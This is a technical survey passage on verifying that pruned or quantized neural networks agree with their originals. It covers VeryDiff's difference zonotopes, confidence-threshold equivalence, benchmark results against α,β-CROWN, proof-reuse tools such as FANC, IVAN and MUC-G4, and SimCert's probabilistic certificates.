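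When one neuron is active and the other unstable, VeryDiff keeps Δ and adds a correction. If the neuron in f' is the active one, the difference is n' − max(0, n), which equals Δ − max(0, −n) because max(0, n) = n + max(0, −n). In an earlier example, n' lay in [0.2, 5] and Δ in [−0.5, 0.5], so n can't fall below −0.3 and the correction never exceeds 0.3. VeryDiff encloses the correction between two parallel lines 0.28 apart.

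### When both neurons are unstable

The output difference z always lies between 0 and Δ, as the proof for NeuroDiff showed. VeryDiff therefore needs two parallel lines that enclose both 0 and Δ for every possible Δ. Suppose Δ runs from l to u, with l negative and u positive. Converted to f' − f, the rule works like this:

1. The lower line equals l at Δ = l and 0 at Δ = u. Its formula is k(Δ − u), with slope k = −l/(u − l). It is never above 0 or Δ.
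2. The upper line has the same slope and lies W higher, where W is the larger of −l and u. The lower line never falls below l, so adding W keeps the upper line at or above 0.
3. The upper line is also never below Δ. At Δ = u it equals W, which is at least u, and at Δ = l it equals l + W, which is above l. Both the line and Δ are linear, so the same holds in between.

For Δ in [−0.1, 0.3], k is 0.25 and W is 0.3, so the lower line is 0.25Δ − 0.075 and the upper line is 0.25Δ + 0.225. NeuroDiff uses the same lower line but a steeper upper line, 0.75Δ + 0.075, which fits more closely.

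| Δ | True range of z | NeuroDiff | VeryDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.1 to 0 | −0.1 to 0 | −0.1 to 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.075 to 0.075 | −0.075 to 0.225 |
| 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 |

NeuroDiff is better at this neuron, with lines 0.2 apart on average instead of 0.3, but VeryDiff gains an advantage in later layers. Suppose one active neuron in the next layer doubles z, another passes it on unchanged, and the output subtracts the second from the first. The result is z, and VeryDiff's formulas simplify to exactly z, giving [−0.1, 0.3]. NeuroDiff's two lines have different slopes, so combining them gives [−0.3, 0.6] unless NeuroDiff has assigned this neuron its own variable. It does so for only a limited number of neurons, starting from the first layer, whereas VeryDiff adds a variable wherever the table requires one.

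The rule is not symmetric between the two networks. If Δ lies in [−0.3, 0.1], the mirror image of the example, VeryDiff's lines allow z to be anything from −0.3 to 0.3, while NeuroDiff's keep it within [−0.3, 0.1]. If Δ is never negative, VeryDiff replaces the formula with the interval from 0 to u, which ReluDiff also uses.

VeryDiff's first bound can therefore be looser than NeuroDiff's. On the small network from the NeuroDiff paper, these rules give a difference bound of [−1.95, 1.75], which is 3.70 wide. ReluDiff's bound is 5.67 wide, NeuroDiff's is 2.83, and the true range is 1.69. The variables added at the last two neurons account for 2.20 of the 3.70, and there is no later layer where they could cancel.

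When a bound is too loose, VeryDiff splits one input's range in half. To choose the input, it adds each input's direct effect on the output, through its coefficient, to its indirect effect, through the neurons it makes unstable. To estimate the indirect effect, VeryDiff records which inputs contributed to each error variable. ReluDiff chose the input with the most effect on the difference between the networks, whereas VeryDiff uses the effects on f and f' themselves. VeryDiff also drops the variables of inputs that can't change, which saves a lot of work when only 15 of 784 pixels are free.

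### Why difference bounds slow down Top-1 checks

To check Top-1 equivalence, VeryDiff takes each pair of classes i and j and looks for an input that f assigns to i and f' scores higher for j. It does this with a linear program, which maximizes a linear formula under linear conditions:

- The formula to maximize is the score of j minus the score of i in f'.
- One set of conditions requires i to have the highest score in f.
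- Another requires the three zonotopes to be consistent, so that f plus the difference equals f'.

If the maximum is 0 or less for every pair, the networks are Top-1 equivalent on the region.

The difference zonotope slightly reduced the number of proofs, although Teuber and colleagues had expected it to help. They attribute this to Top-1 equivalence, which imposes the same condition on both networks. Suppose compression can narrow the gap between i and j by up to 0.3. The property covers every input where f's gap is at least 0, and the difference bound then guarantees only that the gap in f' is at least −0.3. A tighter difference bound doesn't solve this unless it shows that compression never narrows the gap. The researchers therefore consider this a limit of differential verification in general, not just of zonotopes.

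If the property covered only inputs where f's gap is at least 0.6, the same bound would guarantee a gap of at least 0.3 in f', which is enough. A difference bound is useful only if the property requires a larger gap in f than in f'.

Top-1 equivalence is also usually false on large regions, because pruning nearly always moves the class boundaries slightly. The two networks disagree on any input between the old and new boundaries.

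### Agreement where f is confident

δ-Top-1 equivalence requires f' to choose the same class as f wherever f's confidence is at least δ, for a threshold δ from 0.5 up to but not including 1. Confidence here means the output of softmax, a function that turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For class i it is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all classes, where z stands for the scores.

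Softmax isn't linear, so a linear program can't use it directly. VeryDiff replaces the confidence threshold with a minimum gap between scores:

1. If the confidence in class i is at least δ, then exp(zᵢ) is at least δ times the whole sum.
2. Moving exp(zᵢ) to one side gives (1 − δ)exp(zᵢ) ≥ δ times the sum over the other classes.
3. That sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so (1 − δ)exp(zᵢ) ≥ δ exp(zⱼ) for every other class j.
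4. Taking logarithms gives zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

At δ = 0.9, the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. VeryDiff then runs the Top-1 check with the added condition that class i leads every other class in f by at least this gap.

Step 3 loses some precision when there are more than two classes. If the top class leads each of four others by 2.2, its confidence is 9/(9 + 4), or 0.69. The check at δ = 0.9 includes this point, although f is less confident there than the property requires.

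| δ | Required gap | Lowest confidence included, 5 classes | Lowest confidence included, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.996 | 0.991 |

The extra points can't make a proof unsound, because the proof then covers more inputs than it has to. They can prevent a proof at δ = 0.9 if f and f' disagree at a confidence of 0.69 but nowhere above 0.9. VeryDiff's error is 0.21 at δ = 0.9 and 0.03 at δ = 0.99. An earlier approximation by Athavale and colleagues used 35 linear pieces and had the same error at every threshold, at least 0.33 with five classes.

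The new property also makes older difference bounds useful on large regions. These bounds require f to have a margin of 2ε, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 1/(1 + exp(−2ε)). Proving ReluDiff's limit of 1 on the digit classifiers for all ten scores would therefore establish 0.88-Top-1 equivalence, even on a region that includes boundaries between f's classes, because the property doesn't apply near them.

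### Results on pruned aircraft and digit networks

Most of the pruned networks came from earlier work on VeriPrune, a tool that had removed 5% to 30% of the neurons from the ACAS Xu networks and 5% from the digit classifiers. Teuber and colleagues used the same limits as those used for ReluDiff, 0.05 for ACAS Xu and 1 for digits, but applied them to every output instead of one. Each query had two minutes on one processor thread. The two general-purpose verifiers, α,β-CROWN and Marabou, ran on merged networks.

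| Tool | ACAS Xu proved | ACAS Xu disproved | Digits proved | Digits disproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | – | – |

VeryDiff settled all but three of the 306 ACAS Xu queries, and half of them were false. NeuroDiff had proved the same limit on every query when the weights were shortened to 16 bits, so pruning evidently changes a network much more than that.

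On the 701 digit queries, VeryDiff proved twice as many as α,β-CROWN but found far fewer counterexamples. VeryDiff tests only the centre of each box and the inputs that look worst according to its bounds, whereas α,β-CROWN begins with an adversarial attack. Even NNEquiv, which proved nothing on these networks, found 103 counterexamples. Running an attack before VeryDiff would probably settle many of the remaining queries.

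On the ACAS Xu queries that both tools settled, VeryDiff was typically 15 times faster than α,β-CROWN. On the digits, the median speedup was 517-fold, but Teuber and colleagues warn that this may be exaggerated because their settings made α,β-CROWN spend 80% of its time refining the bounds on individual neurons. They consider the number of proofs a fairer comparison. All the tests also ran α,β-CROWN on a single processor thread, so they don't show which tool is faster when α,β-CROWN runs on the graphics processors it was designed for.

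NeuroDiff's program checks only one output, so the researchers compared it with VeryDiff separately on this easier, single-output property. VeryDiff proved 169 ACAS Xu queries to NeuroDiff's 121, and 457 digit queries to NeuroDiff's 410. It was faster by a median factor of 43 on ACAS Xu and 4.5 on the digit queries.

VeryDiff has no completeness guarantee, because it splits only the ranges of individual inputs. For example, if f' doubled every score of f, the two networks would always choose the same class. But some boxes would still contain the boundary between two classes, and loose bounds on those boxes could keep the Top-1 check from ever finishing. The researchers also don't claim that VeryDiff's floating-point arithmetic is sound, so they left out the networks with 16-bit weights.

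### How much the difference zonotope contributes

Teuber and colleagues also ran VeryDiff without its difference zonotope, subtracting the zonotopes of f and f' instead. The numbers below are counts of proofs. The next two subsections describe the jet and rice classifiers.

| Networks | Property | With difference zonotope | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, pruned | ε-equivalence | 150 | 149 |
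| Digits, 5% of neurons pruned | ε-equivalence | 352 | 23 |
| Digits, pruned and retrained | ε-equivalence | 484 | 106 |
| Digits, 5% of neurons pruned | Top-1 | 885 | 895 |
| Digits, pruned and retrained | Top-1 | 1,401 | 1,433 |
| Jets, pruned and retrained | δ-Top-1 | 77 | 73 |
| Rice, pruned | δ-Top-1 | 236 | 200 |
| Rice, pruned and retrained | δ-Top-1 | 347 | 339 |

On ACAS Xu, the difference zonotope had almost no effect on the number of proofs and typically slowed VeryDiff down. These networks have only five inputs, so splitting soon makes the input boxes small enough that bounding each network separately is sufficient. VeryDiff's lead over α,β-CROWN on these networks must therefore come mostly from its fast forward pass and its splitting.

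On the digits, splitting helps little, but the difference zonotope let VeryDiff prove 15 times as many queries. Without it, VeryDiff would have proved far fewer than α,β-CROWN.

For Top-1 equivalence, the loss was only 1% to 2%. Calculating the difference zonotope takes time that VeryDiff could otherwise spend on splitting. VeryDiff also found fewer disagreements when it used the difference zonotope, 53 instead of 74 on the first set of digit networks and 131 instead of 152 on the second.

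### Classifying particle jets at CERN

Collisions in CERN's Large Hadron Collider produce data too quickly for ordinary computers to process. A first filter, built from custom hardware, has to select almost immediately which events to keep. Neural networks could do part of this work by sorting jets (the sprays of particles that collisions produce) into five classes, but only if the networks are very small.

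Teuber and colleagues trained four jet classifiers with 16 inputs and two or four hidden layers of 20 to 80 neurons. They removed 10% to 50% of the neurons and retrained each network for a tenth of an epoch or a full epoch (one pass through the training data), which gave 40 compressed networks. Each input region covered every input within a set number of standard deviations of the average, from 0.1 to 3, rather than a box around a single example. Five region sizes and eight confidence thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9999999 gave 1,600 queries, each with a limit of ten minutes.

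VeryDiff found real disagreements between the original and compressed networks in 1,427 cases. Many probably reflect poor compression, because several networks had lost much of their accuracy. The originals classified about 75% of jets correctly, but the four-layer network's accuracy fell to about 35% after it lost 30% of its neurons.

Of the other 173 queries, VeryDiff proved 77 and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the queries that both proved, VeryDiff's median speedup over α,β-CROWN was 324.5×. α,β-CROWN gave some guarantee for 10 of the 40 networks, and VeryDiff proved an equal or lower threshold for each of those 10. For three of these networks, the best threshold from either tool was 0.9999999, which requires f's output for its top class to exceed every other output by about 16 and may exclude most of the region.

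The approximation of softmax rarely mattered. In 62 queries, VeryDiff's first apparent counterexample was invalid because f's confidence at that point was below δ. Further search found a real counterexample in 52 of these queries and left the other ten unresolved.

VeryDiff proved 73 queries without the difference zonotope, so most of its lead over α,β-CROWN again had another source. But the four extra proofs understate the difference zonotope's benefit, because it helped most at the more useful thresholds. At δ = 0.99, it made one proof 677 times faster. For one network with 10% of its neurons removed, VeryDiff used it to prove 0.9-Top-1 equivalence in 300 seconds. Without it, VeryDiff ran out of time after four times as many splits, having covered only 19% of the region. Three queries were proved only without the difference zonotope. All three had the threshold 0.9999999, where so few inputs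 remain that separate bounds are good enough.

The benefit should also disappear as δ approaches 0.5, where the required gap is 0 and the check becomes ordinary Top-1. The researchers suggest the difference zonotope helps most at some threshold between 0.5 and 0.9.

### Larger weight changes and deeper networks

To study larger changes, Teuber and colleagues trained networks to distinguish two varieties of rice using seven measurements of each grain. They pruned some by up to half without retraining and others by up to 90% with five more epochs of training. With only two classes, the minimum gap matches the confidence threshold exactly.

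The difference zonotope helped most when the weights of f and f' were close, as measured by the absolute difference between them. This difference grows with more pruning, more retraining and more pruned layers. When it was below 20, the median speedup was over 100-fold, and some queries ran more than 1,000 times faster. The benefit was smaller for larger differences, particularly those above 100.

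The difference zonotope still helped with retrained digit classifiers that had lost 21% or 51% of their weights, raising the number of proofs from 106 to 484. But VeryDiff settled only about a quarter of the 3,200 queries on these networks, compared with 59% for the classifiers that had lost 5% of their neurons. Some of the retrained networks were also much larger, so the size of the weight changes may not fully explain the lower rate.

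The speedups were smaller with four hidden layers than with two, probably because approximation errors accumulate from layer to layer. The researchers recommend that engineers who plan to verify a compressed network make it wider rather than deeper.

### When f is confidently wrong

δ-Top-1 equivalence relies on f's confidence being a good guide to where its answers matter. If f is wrong with a confidence of 0.95, a proof at δ = 0.9 guarantees that f' makes the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues showed, by altering images of digits, that confident mistakes like this aren't hard to find.

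The meaning of δ also depends on how f scales its scores. Suppose f's scores for two classes differ by 0.5, which gives a confidence of 0.62. Multiplying all of f's scores by 10 doesn't change its predicted classes but raises that confidence to 0.99, so a guarantee at δ = 0.9 then has to cover the input. If f never reached a confidence of 0.9 in the region, any f' would satisfy the guarantee.

Teuber and colleagues treat f as trustworthy because engineers have already validated it, and they suggest calibration as a remedy for misleading confidence. A well-calibrated network's confidence matches its accuracy, so about 90% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. But calibration is an average over typical inputs, so it is weak evidence that the network's confidence is reliable on inputs chosen by an adversary.

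Because the device runs only f', its user also can't see whether f would have been confident about a particular input. An ordinary difference bound avoids this problem because the margin rule applies to f' too, so any answer that f' gives with a margin of at least 2ε is also f's answer.

### α,β-CROWN and newer work in 2026

α,β-CROWN has remained the leading single-network verifier since these tests. It bounds neurons with sloping lines, as DeepPoly does, but adjusts the slopes to tighten the final bound. If that isn't enough, it splits unstable neurons into their active and inactive cases and includes those conditions in the next bounds. A graphics processor handles many cases at once.

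α,β-CROWN won both tracks of the latest competition, held in July 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). In the regular track, it scored 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400 points and settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries, with one result counted as incorrect. In the extended track, it scored the maximum of 600. Vibecheck came second in both, with 2,278.6 and 574.0 points. Two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

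None of the 13 entrants was a dedicated equivalence verifier, but the competition has begun to accept queries about more than one network, using a new version of its standard format for properties. Ladner and colleagues report that PyRAT, which came third, used zonotopes that relate several networks. One new set of 50 queries, isomorphic_acasxu_2026, appears from its name to compare versions of the ACAS Xu networks, though the organizers had not yet received a description of it. α,β-CROWN had a perfect score in the extended track, so no tool did better than it on this set.

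Differential zonotopes are also used beyond compression. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) applies them to robustness over a whole input space instead of around chosen examples. This check compares two runs of the same network on slightly different inputs, so the only initial difference is in the inputs. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) uses zonotopes for the problem that QEBVerif addressed. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) deals with systematic splitting for properties that relate several runs or networks. VeryDiff has no completeness guarantee for the splitting part of its search.

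## 2022–2026: reused proofs, guarantees for most inputs, and the size of network reached

If f' only needs to meet one particular requirement, a verifier can prove that requirement directly, without bounding the difference between f' and f. Reusing parts of an earlier proof for f can shorten the work, and several tools have done this since 2022. SimCert still bounds the difference, but requires f and f' to agree on most inputs instead of all.

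### Templates from the middle of a proof

*Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) introduced FANC, which saves part of a proof for f as a template. A template is a box of values at one hidden layer that a verifier has already proved will produce the required output. To check a new input region, the verifier passes it through the network only as far as that layer. If the resulting box fits inside the template, the property holds and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

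In the paper's example, two hidden neurons have the sums 5x₁ + 5x₂ and 5x₁ − 5x₂. The template allows the first sum to lie in [0.5, 3.5] and the second in [−2, 1]. For x₁ in [0, 0.1] and x₂ in [0.3, 0.4], the sums lie in [1.5, 2.5] and [−2, −1], so this input region fits the template. Two other input regions also fit, and one proof about the later layers covers all three.

Compression changes the weights of those later layers, so FANC must prove each template again on f'. Compression can also push a region's box slightly outside the template. To allow for this, FANC runs the unaltered image through both networks up to the template's layer and uses the differences to choose where to widen the template. If a region still doesn't fit, the verifier continues to the output as usual, so FANC proves everything the ordinary verifier would.

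Templates save time only if many regions can share them. An attacker who may change any 2 × 2 patch of a 28 × 28 image can choose from 729 positions, and each is a separate region. When every pixel can change slightly, an image has only one region, so FANC gives no overall speedup.

Ugare and colleagues tested FANC on robustly trained image classifiers. It sped up verification of quantized networks by a median factor of 1.55 and a maximum of 4.1. On one digit-recognition network, the speedup was 2.78 with 60% of the weights removed and 1.09 with 70% removed. At 80% and 90%, verification was slightly slower with FANC than without it. Verifying the original and nine pruned versions took 171 seconds per image instead of 298, including the time to make templates. As with CEG4N, the proofs don't cover integer arithmetic.

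*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much time templates can save. If a network has L layers, the template is at layer k, and a share ρ of regions fit it, the saving is ρ(L − k)/L of the original time, minus the time spent making and checking templates. With seven layers, a template at the second and 90% of regions fitting, the saving is at most 64%, a 2.8-fold speedup. If only 10% fit, the saving is at most 7%, which making and checking templates can easily outweigh. In tests on single networks, always using templates at the same layers made verification up to 14% slower when few regions fitted.

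The researchers trace many of these failures to unstable neurons. A template must allow for every neuron that is unstable in any region it covers. If different regions make different neurons unstable, a template wide enough for all of them is often too loose to prove anything. Their tool, FastCert, tries 200 sample regions first and uses templates only where they should save time. They did not test FastCert on compressed copies, where changed weights can also cause regions to fall outside a template.

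### Reusing the tree of cases

FANC uses an incomplete verifier. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, which reuses the work of a complete one. That verifier splits unstable neurons, producing a tree of cases. The property holds if the verifier proves every leaf, meaning every case it didn't split further.

The leaves cover the whole input region whatever the weights are, because a neuron's sum is always either negative or not. Proving every leaf on f' therefore proves the property for f', even though the tree came from f. If a leaf is too hard to prove on f', IVAN splits it further.

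In the paper's example, the verifier calculates nine bounds to prove a property of f, and would need nine more to prove it of f' from scratch. The tree from the first proof has five leaves, so starting from those takes only five calculations. IVAN also removes splits that barely improved the bounds on f. Removing one such split reduces the tree to three leaves, and the property holds for f' at all three.

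The table shows how many times faster IVAN was than a verifier that started from scratch on the quantized network.

| Network | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| Digits, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 |
| Digits, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 1.87 | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-10, deeper | 3.21 | 1.25 |

The speedup was always smaller at 8 bits, where the weights change more. Hard queries sped up the most. The time for one fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7 because IVAN reduced a tree of 345 cases to 28 and had to check only 14 of them.

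Ugare and colleagues also prove how much the last layer's weights can change before the old tree may stop working. Suppose one output must stay above a limit, and the proof for f shows that it does so by at least 0.5 at every leaf. Suppose also that the values entering the last layer never have a combined length (the square root of the sum of their squares) above 10. If the last-layer weights change by a combined length of at most 0.05, such as 100 weights changing by 0.005 each, the output moves by at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the old tree still works for f'. The theorem assumes that the earlier layers are unchanged, but the experiments didn't require this.

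*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) mentions a later extension that also estimates how much more each case needs to be split. According to the paper, this family of methods requires f and f' to have the same architecture and similar weights.

### Reusing contradictions

*MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) also accepts pruned networks, which have had neurons or connections removed. Its solver searches for an input that violates the property, setting one neuron at a time to on or off. The search reaches a dead end when no violating input could produce the chosen states.

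Often only a few of those states cause the contradiction. In the paper's example, a path fixes three neurons, but the contradiction remains after the solver drops the third neuron and then the second. The remaining condition, "the first neuron is off", is a minimal unsatisfiable core because dropping it would remove the contradiction. In a network with ten unstable neurons, this core rules out 512 of the 1,024 combinations of states, while a core with three neurons would rule out 128.

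A finished proof for f contains enough cores to rule out every combination of states. For f', the solver checks whether each core is still contradictory with the new weights. If they all are, the proof is complete. If a core is no longer contradictory, the solver searches the combinations that contain it. If f violated the property, the solver starts with the combination that produced f's counterexample.

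The solver has to recheck the cores because f' is a different network. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* that contradictions can be reused without rechecking if the network stays the same and the new query only narrows the old one. In their tests, this reuse made verification up to 1.9 times faster.

Li and Li measured the share of each proof's cores that survived compression. On quantized ACAS Xu networks, every proof kept at least 90% of its cores, and 17.4% of proofs kept all of them. On digit classifiers with a fifth of their connections removed, only 47.2% of proofs kept 80% or more, and 16.7% kept less than 20%.

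Li and Li's explanation is that quantization mostly preserves which neurons are on and off, while pruning can disrupt the relationships between neurons. A contradiction with some slack still holds after a small change in every weight, but removing a connection can destroy a contradiction that depends on it. This is plausible, but the experiments can't separate the effect of the compression method from that of the network, because Li and Li tested quantization only on aircraft networks and pruning only on digit networks.

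They report that the cores made their solver 14.1 times faster on average after quantization and 9.2 times faster after pruning. With the cores, the solver also solved 34.2% and 19.0% of the queries, respectively, that it had previously left unsolved. But in three of the pruned cases, the cores made the search much slower.

Li and Li compared MUC-G4 with a basic solver they wrote to isolate the effect of the cores, and they acknowledge that the solver's overall speed may be unsatisfactory. They give running times only as fractions of the time limit. The results therefore don't show whether MUC-G4 is faster than running α,β-CROWN on f' from scratch. The networks had at most 300 hidden neurons, and Li and Li assumed that pruning left the surviving weights unchanged. Retraining those weights wouldn't make the method unsound, since the solver checks every core on f', but more cores would probably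 fail that check.

### When a direct proof is better

FANC, IVAN and MUC-G4 prove the property directly for f', so f doesn't need to satisfy it by a margin. Suppose a steering angle must not exceed 20, f never outputs more than 19.5, and f' never outputs more than 19.8. If the best bound on the difference between their outputs is 1, it only shows that f' outputs at most 20.5, which is too weak to prove the limit. A direct proof can succeed here, and also where f breaks the limit but compression happens to correct the mistake.

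However, a direct proof covers only one property and doesn't establish that the networks behave alike, while a single difference bound can transfer many properties. Reusing a proof also requires someone to have verified f and saved the template, tree or cores.

### SimCert's guarantee for most inputs

SimCert certifies that f' stays within ε of f on at least a fraction γ of the input region, measured by volume. Li and colleagues argue that worst-case proof is often too strict. It fails if the outputs differ by more than ε on a single input, so engineers may reject an efficient network because of a negligible risk. Designers usually promise only that a system will work with high probability. A failed proof also doesn't show whether the difference exceeds ε on 0.5% of inputs or 10%.

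SimCert first calculates linear lower and upper bounds on the difference, as NeuroDiff does. It then treats the inputs as independent random numbers, so each bound is a weighted sum of them and is rarely far from its average. The difference can exceed ε only when the upper bound does, and can fall below −ε only when the lower bound does. SimCert calculates an upper limit on the probability of each event and subtracts both limits from 1 to get γ.

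Let t be the distance from a bound's average to the limit. Two standard inequalities restrict the probability that the bound crosses it:

- Hoeffding's inequality gives exp(−2t²/R²), where R is the width of the bound's range.
- Bernstein's inequality gives exp(−t²/(2σ² + 2Mt/3)), where σ² is the variance and M is the greatest distance from the average.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range, so its bound must cover variances as large as R²/4, which occurs when half the values fall at each end. A single input spread evenly over its range has a variance of only R²/12, and Bernstein's inequality uses this smaller value.

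The paper's example has one input x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a limit of 0.5. The difference f' − f lies between −0.03x − 0.40 and −0.09x + 0.45.

| | Upper bound above 0.5 | Lower bound below −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance t | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Range R | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Variance σ² | 0.0027 | 0.0003 |
| Greatest distance M | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Hoeffding's limit on the probability | 0.857 | 0.004 |
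| Bernstein's limit on the probability | 0.743 | 0.021 |

Hoeffding's inequality certifies agreement on 1 − 0.857 − 0.004 = 0.139 of the region, and Bernstein's on 1 − 0.743 − 0.021 = 0.236. The linear bounds support a much higher figure, at least 78%, because the upper bound exceeds 0.5 only when x is below −0.56, which is 22% of the range, and the lower bound never falls below −0.43. With many input variables, this exact share is harder to calculate, and the inequalities become more useful.

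The SimCert paper's rule for passing bounds through a weighted sum is wrong for negative weights because it doesn't swap the lower and upper bounds. If a value lies in [0, 1] and its weight is −2, the product lies in [−2, 0], but the printed rule gives a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of −2. The paper separates positive and negative coefficients only when it turns formulas into numbers, which is too late to correct the error. SimCert's program may handle the signs correctly, but a program that followed the printed rule could issue false certificates.

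### What the relaxed guarantee gains

Li and colleagues compared SimCert with PROVEN, an earlier framework that uses Hoeffding's inequality. On all 45 ACAS Xu networks, SimCert gave a narrower range for the share of inputs on which f and f' agree. For digit classifiers with 15 pixels allowed to vary, the researchers measured how far those pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change while the networks still agreed on 99.99% of the region. Bernstein's inequality increased this radius from 0.021 to 0.032 on a 3×1024 network and from 0.012 to 0.017 on a 4×1024 network.

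For a CIFAR-10 classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons, the researchers also used NeuroDiff to find the radius within which the limit holds for every input. They pruned the network by up to 15%, loosened ε as they pruned more, and let 30 pixels vary.

| Pruned | ε | Every input (NeuroDiff) | 99.99% (PROVEN) | 99.99% (SimCert) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
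| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

Giving up the guarantee on 0.01% of the region increased the radius by 9% to 20%. (The paper's discussion gives the smallest gain as 15.7%, which doesn't match its table.) With 30 free inputs, a 20% larger radius means about 240 times the volume, which is a substantial gain if inputs are random. Against an adversary, NeuroDiff's slightly smaller box is more useful because the proof covers every input in it.

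An adversary chooses inputs instead of drawing them at random. Suppose each of 784 pixels can change the difference between the networks' outputs by up to 0.01 in either direction. Random changes mostly cancel, so the difference stays within about 0.63 for 99.99% of inputs. An adversary can raise it to 7.84 by pushing every pixel in the harmful direction. A certificate with ε = 0.63 and γ = 0.9999 would be correct even though this attack is possible. Goodfellow and colleagues relied on the same accumulation of small changes when they altered digits. The certificate also doesn't limit how much the networks can differ on the inputs it leaves out.

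Where inputs really are random, as with sensor noise, testing can provide nearly the same assurance. If f' exceeded the limit on more than 0.01% of the region, the chance that 92,000 random inputs would all miss the failures would be at most about 0.01%. An engineer can run this test on networks of any architecture. SimCert's result doesn't depend on which inputs are sampled, but SimCert works only on networks for which it can calculate useful linear bounds.

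### How large a network the methods have reached

The main results for ReluDiff, NeuroDiff, QEBVerif, VeryDiff and SimCert are all on fully connected networks. The largest of these networks appears to be the CIFAR-10 classifier in the SimCert experiments, which has 10,240 hidden neurons and about 23 million weights. The table compares it with the networks in the other experiments described here.

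| Tool | What it proves | Largest network tested | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUC-G4 | A property of f' | ACAS Xu, fully connected | 300 |
| NeuroDiff, in 2020 | A difference bound | Digits, fully connected | 4,096 |
| FANC | A property of f' | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 8,960 |
| IVAN | A property of f' | Digits, convolutional | 9,508 |
| NeuroDiff, in the SimCert tests | A difference bound | CIFAR-10, fully connected | 10,240 |

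Verification gets harder with the number of pixels that can vary, as well as with the number of neurons. The proofs for the CIFAR-10 classifier cover changes to 30 of the image's 1,024 pixels, but an adversary might change all of them.

FANC and IVAN handled convolutional networks, but they proved robustness rather than agreement with f. Convolution shouldn't seriously hinder difference bounds. A convolutional layer computes weighted sums, reusing a small set of weights across the image, so ReluDiff's rule for weighted sums applies unchanged. Engineers can also merge two convolutional networks and give the result to a single-network verifier.

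Work on single-network verifiers often uses datasets of the same size. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sped up the search by splitting several neurons at once instead of one at a time. This reduced the average verification time by 17% to 30% on 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 queries.

The language models that engineers now quantize are far larger than the CIFAR-10 classifier. The biggest reward models that Shewale and colleagues reduced to 4 bits have eight billion parameters, about 350 times as many. Li and colleagues leave transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to future work.

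Transformers are harder to analyse for reasons besides size. They multiply pairs of values that both depend on the input, whereas a fully connected layer multiplies each value by a fixed weight. ReluDiff's rule for a single connection still applies to the difference between two such products, but a range replaces the known weight, which makes the bound looser. A differential verifier would also need rules for the softmax and rescaling steps in each layer.

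Memory is another obstacle. A language model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers and reads 1,000 tokens has about 4.1 million input values. If all of them can vary, writing each of a layer's 4.1 million values as a linear formula of the inputs takes about 17 trillion coefficients, or 67 terabytes at four bytes each. If only one token can vary, the same layer needs 67 gigabytes.

Text also makes the input region harder to choose. A small box around an image contains images that look almost the same, but rewording a prompt replaces whole tokens, which can move the input far outside any small box. Measurements such as Felicio's flip rates avoid these difficulties, but they aren't proofs.
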